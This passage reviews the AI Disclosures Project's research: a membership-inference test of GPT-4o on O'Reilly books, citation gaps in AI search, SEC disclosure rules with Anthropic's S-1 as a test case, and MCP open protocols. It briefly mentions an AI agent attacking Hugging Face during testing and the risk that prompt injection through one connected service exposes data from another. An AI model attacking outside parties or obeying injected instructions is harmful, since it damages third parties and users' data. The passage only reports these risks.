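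Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on "x-risk" ideology, their name for a focus on unlikely but catastrophic futures. Commercial incentives do not easily explain why universities, which have no product to protect, still reached only 6 percent. The researchers suggest that academics cannot get the data they would need, and that the same ideology has spread to some university centres. Either could be right, but counting papers does not test these explanations.

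*IEEE Access* published the study in 2026. In the revised abstract, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) still say that attention to deployment has declined partly because existential risk concerns "have taken precedence". The attack on Hugging Face makes this shift look less like a mistake. The attack happened during testing, so research on how models behave before release can concern real harm to outsiders.

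### The test on O'Reilly's books

Copyright had the fewest papers of any area in the table. The project's other two studies both deal with how AI companies use other people's work. The first, *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), tested whether OpenAI had trained its models on 34 copyrighted books from O'Reilly Media.

O'Reilly founded and runs that publisher, which would benefit if AI companies had to pay for books. He had also raised the idea of paying authors with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but writes on O'Reilly Media's site that Altman never got back to him. He decided to investigate after reports that Meta had trained its models on LibGen, a large collection of pirated books. His role at the publisher is a conflict of interest, but it also gave the researchers lawful access to the full text of its books, including parts only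 paying customers can read.

The researchers used a method called DE-COP, a multiple-choice test. It works as follows:

1. Take a passage from a book and have an AI model write three paraphrases of it.
2. Show the original and the paraphrases to the model under test, and ask which is the exact text. A model that guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time.
3. Repeat this for many passages to get a score for each book.
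4. Compare the scores of books published before the model's training data ended with those of books published afterwards, which it should not have seen.

The fourth step is needed because a model might recognise the original for other reasons, such as a human author's style. If those were the only reasons, it should do about equally well on both groups of books.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate the two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one. Suppose three older books score 45, 38 and 30 percent on the multiple-choice test, and two newer ones score 35 and 25. The older book scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of an older book with a newer one, so the AUROC is 83 percent. An AUROC of 50 percent would mean that the scores do not separate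 the groups at all.

For GPT-4o, released in 2024, the AUROC was 82 percent on paywalled text and 64 percent on the free previews of the same books. These scores mean that the model recognised passages from older books more often than passages from newer ones, and that the difference was larger for paywalled text. They do not measure how much of the text OpenAI used to train the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier model, had the reverse pattern, with 54 percent on paywalled text and 64 percent on public text. GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model, recognised neither.

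These figures are imprecise because they come from only 34 books. If half the books fell on each side of the cutoff, a standard formula would give a 95 percent margin of error of about 14 points either way for the 82 percent figure and about 19 points for the 64 percent figure. GPT-4o's result on paywalled text is still well above chance, but the other comparisons are much less certain. In a revised version of the paper, Rosenblat and colleagues treat the difference between paywalled and public text as a secondary result, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's reverse pattern is not statistically significant.

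Earlier descriptions of the paper were more confident. The Social Science Research Council (2025) said it revealed that OpenAI had trained its models on non-public copyrighted content. Strauss writes on his website that the role of such data in OpenAI's training has "increased significantly over time". That claim depends on comparing GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is now the study's weakest part.

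A common objection to membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data, is that older and newer texts differ in more than their dates. Books about software change quickly, and a model may pick out the original wording more easily when its training covered the subject. Strauss argues that the GPT-4o Mini results rule this out, because that model's training data ended at the same time as GPT-4o's and it showed no such pattern. The comparison helps, but a smaller model may be worse at detecting subtle clues as well as at memorizing books. The public previews are probably a better check because they come from the same books as the paywalled text, so a difference in dates alone should affect both about equally. But previews may contain more introductory material, which could be easier to paraphrase convincingly.

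Parts of two books that the researchers treated as unseen had come out early. If OpenAI trained on those parts, the model would have recognised more of the newer books, and the AUROC would have been too low, understating the main result.

If GPT-4o did learn the paywalled passages, it could have done so without OpenAI getting past O'Reilly's paywall. The text could have come from collections of pirated books, such as LibGen and Books3, or from passages that readers had quoted elsewhere online. When asked in the comments on their newsletter, Asimov's Addendum, the researchers said they did not know how the access took place. The study is moderately good evidence that paywalled text reached the model, but it is not evidence of how the text got there or that OpenAI sought it out. Strauss lists the paper as forthcoming in the journal *AI and Ethics*.

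### Pages read and pages cited

A model can also use other people's work after training, by searching the web when someone asks a question. Websites usually earn money from visitors, but a reader who gets a complete answer from an AI system may never visit the site, though a citation gives them a link to follow.

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, measured how often these systems give such credit. Their data came from LMArena, a site where users ask two models the same question and compare the answers. The final sample contained 13,929 answers to about 7,000 questions, all from March and April 2025. The answers came from 11 versions of three model families: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar.

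The attribution gap is the number of relevant pages a system reads to answer a question minus the number it cites. If it reads ten relevant pages and cites three or four, the gap is six or seven. The paper's summary gives roughly these figures for Sonar, but in the detailed results the median Sonar answer drew on ten pages and cited five.

The researchers estimated the gap in two steps, because many answers had no gap at all. They first estimated the chance that an answer leaves any page uncited, then the number of uncited pages when it does. Multiplying the two gives the expected gap. These are their estimates for a typical question about current affairs, with the middle column worked out from the other two:

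| Model family | Chance of any gap | Uncited pages when there is a gap | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 1.7 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 70.3% | 4.3 | 3.04 |
| Sonar | 99.3% | 3.1 | 3.12 |

The calculation assumes five pages per answer, half the number Sonar usually read, so it understates Sonar's actual gap. Gemini had a similar expected gap for a different reason. It gave no citations in 92 percent of its answers, and in 34 percent it recorded no search.

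GPT-4o's gap probably only looks small because its logs seem to include little beyond the pages it cites, and 7 percent of its citations were to pages missing from the logs. In limited tests of OpenAI's own search product, the researchers saw it visit far more pages. A company that keeps poor records therefore scores better on this measure.

Strauss and colleagues call the gap "exploitation", a term classical economists used for an owner taking the difference between what an input contributes and what it costs. The term depends on each uncited page having contributed something, which the researchers could not check, so they assumed that every page in the logs was relevant. But a system might read ten pages, find the answer in three and reasonably cite only those. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) also notes that general knowledge may not require a citation, though it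 is hard to separate from specialised knowledge. This may help explain why games and creative writing had one of the highest shares of answers without citations, at 40 percent.

The researchers also estimated how many more citations a system gives when it reads one more page. For each question, they compared the difference in pages read by the two competing models with the difference in citations. Their estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, or about two to four and a half extra citations for every ten extra pages. Versions of Sonar had both the lowest and the highest estimates. Strauss and colleagues conclude that how a company designs its search system matters more than which company it is, and that technical limits do not prevent better citation.

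Treating these figures as properties of individual models can be misleading, because a model's figure can depend on how its rival behaves. One version of Gemini was among the best, at around 0.43, even though Gemini hardly ever cited anything. In an invented example, Gemini answers two questions, reading four pages and citing none each time. Its rival reads ten pages and cites five on the first question, then reads four and cites two on the second. Between the two questions, Gemini's shortfall falls from six pages to zero and from five citations to two. That is a change of three citations for six pages, or 0.5, and all of it comes from the rival.

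Each estimate therefore reflects both a model's behavior and that of its opponents. Comparisons between versions of Sonar are safer because those versions had broadly similar opponents. Among them, the versions built for step-by-step reasoning did about twice as well as some of the others. This supports the claim that design matters, though the exact range deserves little weight.

Strauss lists the study as forthcoming in *Data for Policy*. Its figures describe the spring of 2025, and newer systems have since replaced all the models it covers. Anyone repeating the study would face the same difficulty with the logs, because a smaller gap could mean either that a company had started to credit more of the pages its system reads or that it had stopped recording them.

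## Disclosure rules and open protocols as remedies

Most of the information Strauss wants about AI companies is in records that only the companies hold. He and his co-authors propose requiring the companies to publish more about how they make money, and using open protocols to make it easier for customers to take their data elsewhere.

### How disclosure puts pressure on a company

A company that offers shares to the American public files a prospectus, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. It then files a 10-K every year and a 10-Q every quarter, and reports certain important events on Form 8-K within four business days. Investors who dislike what they read can sell their shares, and lenders can charge more. Shareholders can sue if the company misled them, and the SEC can also bring a case.

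Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, argue that disclosure rewards well-run companies with cheaper capital. Suppose a company raises $10 billion from investors who want a return of 8 percent a year. If its filings reveal poor control of its AI systems and investors then want 9 percent, the weakness costs it $100 million a year. The company should be willing to spend up to that amount on fixing it. But if the damage falls on outsiders and never reaches the company's profits, investors have no financial reason to want a higher return, so disclosure doesn't create this incentive.

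### What annual reports leave out

While at UCL, Strauss wrote the 2021 report *Crouching tiger, hidden dragons* with O'Reilly, Mazzucato and the economist Josh Ryan-Collins. It describes how the rules for the 10-K help large technology companies conceal market power. The four developed the subject in a 2023 paper, *Regulating Big Tech: The Role of Enhanced Disclosures*.

A 10-K mainly reports financial information. Under US accounting rules, a company generally has to report a business line separately if it accounts for a tenth of revenue, profits or assets. A free product can have a billion users and still fall below that threshold, even if it attracts the attention that the company sells elsewhere. A 10-K can show that Amazon's advertising revenue is growing, but finding out whether the advertisements made search results worse requires collecting the results, as Strauss and his co-authors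 did.

They wanted companies to publish operating metrics, such as how many people use a product each month, how long they stay and what its algorithms optimise for. They also called for a "monetization narrative" in the 10-K, explaining how the company turns users' data and attention into revenue. Managers already track many of these figures, so collecting them should cost little. But rivals would also see the published figures, and sellers who knew exactly what a ranking rewarded could exploit it.

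### Materiality and AI incidents

Materiality is the legal test for what a company must tell investors. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In 1988 the Court added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

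For example, a 5 percent chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $100 million. Investors would care about that in a company that earns $500 million a year, but probably not in one that earns $50 billion. So the same incident is generally less likely to be material at a larger company. But there is no fixed cutoff, and a small sum can be material if, say, it conceals a crime.

Strauss and his co-authors want the SEC to treat AI as it treated cyber security. The SEC issued guidance on cyber risks in 2011. Its 2023 rule gave companies four business days to report a cyber incident once they judged it material, and required a yearly account of how they manage such risks. The AI version would have the same two parts:

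- **A new item on Form 8-K.** Companies would report an AI incident that had a meaningful effect on the business, such as a model that misprices loans or the sudden loss of an outside model on which a product depends. Changing a model would not count unless the change had such an effect.
- **A standing section in the 10-K.** Companies would describe where they use AI, who oversees it, how they test it and which suppliers they depend on.

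The paper's evidence for a gap in current reporting comes from 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made between November 2022 and September 2025. An OpenAI model rated 66.6 percent of the 7,440 filings with enough text as positive, 18.4 percent as negative and 15.1 percent as neutral. Risks and safety measures rarely appeared. This is suggestive, but there is no comparison with 8-K filings on other subjects. Companies use the form to announce deals and results, so filings about new factories might be just as positive.

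The case for copying the cyber rule is also weaker than it looks. Strauss and colleagues write that the rule "seems to have worked", but they cite the rule itself, which the SEC issued before anyone could observe its effects. They also describe a "near exponential" rise in shareholder class actions over misleading AI statements, based on 7 cases in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025.

### Anthropic's filing as a test

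In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was considering a public share offering. The project's newsletter responded with *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* (2025), which asked whether a filing would reveal monthly active users, circular revenue deals, liabilities over training data, and what Anthropic optimises its models for. That list can now be compared with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company made public on 26 October 2026. On 10 November Anthropic set a price range and planned to raise about $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*.

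Anthropic disclosed that 11,900 business customers each bring in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). This count is a good guide to revenue but can't replace monthly active users, since a bank with 10,000 employees using Claude counts once. User numbers may also matter less for Anthropic than for a social media company, because Anthropic charges many customers for use and does not depend on selling their attention to advertisers.

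Anthropic's IPO filing is most informative about circular deals, in which a supplier funds a customer that then spends the money with that supplier. Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Under its deal with the chipmaker Broadcom, Anthropic can pay its chip rent with notes, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Interest on the notes accumulates at 9 percent instead of falling due in cash, which doubles such a debt in about eight years.

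Tully counts seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, 70 percent of it non-cancellable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, puts the total at about $800 billion, perhaps because he includes commitments outside those seven contracts. Anthropic made 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through online marketplaces run by cloud companies. Those sales are not necessarily circular, since the buyers can be unrelated businesses, but they make Anthropic dependent on companies that also invest in it and compete with it.

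Anyone can now check these relationships against the partners' own filings. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, identified 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found only four that both sides named. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company. Akamai reported the deal on Form 8-K, but Anthropic's amended prospectus does not mention Akamai. The materiality test could lead to this omission, because the deal is under 2 percent of Anthropic's roughly $800 billion in commitments.

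**Training data.** The newsletter expected details of the $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books Anthropic had copied from pirate collections. The settlement pays roughly $3,000 a book for about 500,000 books. A judge approved it in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell have since sued over songs, according to The Business Index's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement Didn't Stop This Lawsuit* (2026). *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors in the filing that courts have not settled how copyright law applies to training, and that it believes in good faith that its use is fair. Investors can't work out from this how much a defeat would cost.

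The project considered the most important item to be what the models are optimised for. Developers adjust a trained model by rewarding some answers over others, and the project wanted to know whether commercial goals influence those rewards. If Anthropic trained Claude to prolong conversations because longer ones bring in more money, the project argued, investors should know. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, went through the company's filing closely and drew ten conclusions, mostly about money, control of the company and its attitude to danger. None concerns what the training rewards, but a list of highlights is weak evidence about whether a 335-page prospectus discloses this.

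The newsletter predicted "immense pressure" on Anthropic to make money from its users because no leading AI developer was profitable. Parekh reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, though it still lost $693 million on operations over the half-year. A profitable company can also want to make more money from its users, but the argument now needs a different basis.

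### Boilerplate, private firms and the public

Companies can satisfy a disclosure rule with standard warnings that contain very little information. As evidence, Strauss and colleagues cite a finding by Arize AI, a software company, that 56 percent of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports. They also cite an academic study that found companies such as Netflix and Salesforce described their AI risks only superficially. The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 filing take up 69,800 words, about 30 percent of the document, and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It is hard to see how an investor would price that risk. Mowshowitz thinks S-1 filings are mostly repetitive boilerplate but have important parts worth finding.

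The useful parts of Anthropic's filing were mostly sums, dates and the names of counterparties. Existing rules require many of these, including details of related-party contracts worth more than $120,000. This suggests that a new AI section in the 10-K should require specific figures wherever possible. A requirement to "discuss AI risks" would probably produce more pages like the existing ones.

Private companies can avoid most of this disclosure. Before 2012, a company with 500 shareholders generally had to start reporting to the public. That year, the JOBS Act raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors, and stopped counting employees paid in shares. Investors can also pool their money in a special purpose vehicle, which counts as one shareholder. Forty such vehicles with 100 investors each would count as 40 shareholders, not 4,000. Strauss and his colleagues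 suggest counting the investors in each vehicle, and requiring a company to report once it has raised a certain amount privately, for example $1 billion.

Anthropic's offering shows that the need for capital can bring a company into the public system without such a change, but it came only after Anthropic had signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI is still private. It has published useful cases of its own agents misbehaving, but it decides which cases to describe and how much to reveal. State law can reach private companies too. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The SEC, by contrast, had relied mainly on guidance, staff letters and cases against companies that exaggerated their use of AI, as of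 October 2025, when Strauss and his co-authors wrote.

The most serious objection is that investors and the public need different information. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the prospectus describes harms in terms of what they might cost Anthropic. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover the harms to everyone else. He notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing their skills. He promotes his own register of AI harms as a source for such a statement.

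Harm to outsiders can become material to investors, but usually only after someone makes the company pay. Authors' losses became material when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Shoppers who each lose a dollar or two to a worse search page are unlikely ever to sue. An agent that attacks another company during a test could also do real damage without affecting its developer's share price. The proposal from Strauss and colleagues is therefore better suited to financial dependence and product failures than to the dangers that worry AI safety researchers most.

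### From labels to protocols

The AI Disclosures Project sees little value in the kind of disclosure that legislators have favoured, a notice that AI made an image or that a customer is talking to a machine. In *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think* (2025), the project compares these notices to ingredient labels on food, which are sometimes useful but tell people little about how the business works. A label also gives people few options beyond using or avoiding the product.

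The project's proposed alternative comes from the internet. When someone opens a web page, the browser looks up the site's numerical address in a public directory, requests the page and states which formats it can read. The server replies in a form that any browser understands. Each step discloses information that the other side can act on at once, without a contract or permission. The project therefore treats protocols as a form of disclosure. It calls for AI standards to begin small and grow, as internet standards did, because a complete plan made in advance would probably fail.

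Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss applied this to competition in a July 2025 article, *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies*. Much of their interest is in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic began and which connects AI applications to outside data and tools. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a free hour next week:

1. The user connects the assistant to a calendar through an MCP server, a small program that provides access to it, and signs in to grant permission.
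2. The server sends the assistant a list of the actions it offers, such as "list events", and the information each one needs.
3. The model compares this list with the user's request and chooses an action.
4. The assistant sends the request to the server in MCP's standard format, often after asking the user to approve it.
5. The server fetches the events and returns them. The assistant adds them to the text the model is working from, and the model answers.

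An open protocol lets different assistants use the same server. Connecting 5 assistants to 20 services could take 100 separate pieces of software without a standard, but it takes 25 with one, because each assistant and service needs to support the protocol only once. This helps new companies most, since they can't expect 20 services to build something specially for them.

An assistant's memory is harder to move to another service than a calendar, which is easy to transfer. After a year, it may include a user's preferences, past projects and ways of working, usually stored in the maker's own systems. If a rival were worth $5 a month more to the user, but reteaching it all this took $60 worth of time, the user would need a year to break even on switching. If transferring the memory took only $5 worth of effort, the user would break even in a month, and the first company would have to keep improving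 or lower its price.

MCP makes this possible but does not require it. A company can let its assistant read from other services and still refuse to export what the assistant has learned. Portable memory also creates security risks, because a single store of personal information is valuable to thieves, and a prompt injection attack through one connected service may expose data from another.

### How control can return

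The word "prevent" in the article's title is too strong, given what the project itself has written. The project acknowledges in its post on labels that Google, Amazon and Meta built their dominant positions on the internet's open standards. A month after the article, the same three people published *Protocols and Power*, which examines how technical standards concentrate power in a few companies, according to the AI Disclosures Project's *Research & Publications*. A December 2025 newsletter post, *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, discussed what its subtitle calls "the bundling problem and the thin line between product and protocol", according to the Social Science Research Council.

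Bundling lets a company support an open protocol and still keep most of the benefit. The company might connect its assistant to every calendar but make its own calendar the default, or give its own calendar features that the protocol does not cover. Users could leave, but they would lose something by doing so.

Control can also return through the assistant's choices. If two ticket sellers both offer MCP servers, the assistant decides which one to contact, and the user may never see the other. The assistant's position is close to Amazon's in the theory of attention rents, except that the user sees one result instead of a page of them. The newsletter made a similar point when it asked Anthropic to explain how Claude chooses between tools. An open protocol gives a seller access to the market but does not guarantee a fair ranking, so the project still needs disclosure of how sellers are ranked.

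One safeguard is that the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now helps govern MCP. However, its founders were Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block, and its leading members include Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft. These companies have the engineers to maintain a standard, but they also have the most to gain from steering it. In *The Architecture of Participation*, O'Reilly (2026) adds that open models still need data centres and that a few companies own most of the large ones, a problem no software protocol can solve.

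### The Bellagio meeting

From 27 April to 1 May 2026 the project, by then outside the Council, gathered 20 people at the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, Italy. They discussed how to design AI markets so that people share in the income when AI systems use their work. The guests included the economists Jacques Crémer and Nicole Immorlica, several engineers who maintain parts of MCP, and Mark Nottingham, who has co-written a draft standard for charging AI companies when their software collects web pages.

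The programme in the AI Disclosures Project's *Missing Mechanisms for the Future Human+AI Economy* shows that some of the proposals were already fairly concrete. Alex Hancock of Block demonstrated an agent that reads web content through MCP and handles credit and payment for it. Rosenblat presented "Skills Cards" for judging the quality of reusable instructions that people write for agents. Alissa Cooper, a former chair of the internet's main standards body, presented the idea of a neutral public index of the web, open to everyone on equal terms. Paul Farrow of Microsoft led a discussion of the company's marketplace, where publishers can sell content to AI systems.

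The results are harder to assess. O'Reilly wrote on 17 June that the project was putting the working groups' prototypes on its website, but the project's account of the meeting lists only a report to donors and describes the prototypes as still to come. Neither source mentions a company adopting any of the prototypes. MCP Apps, an extension that two participants helped create, already works in ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, but it came out of earlier work. Four of the 20 participants worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, and the project lists no participants from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A payment system would need support from those companies' assistants to reach most users.
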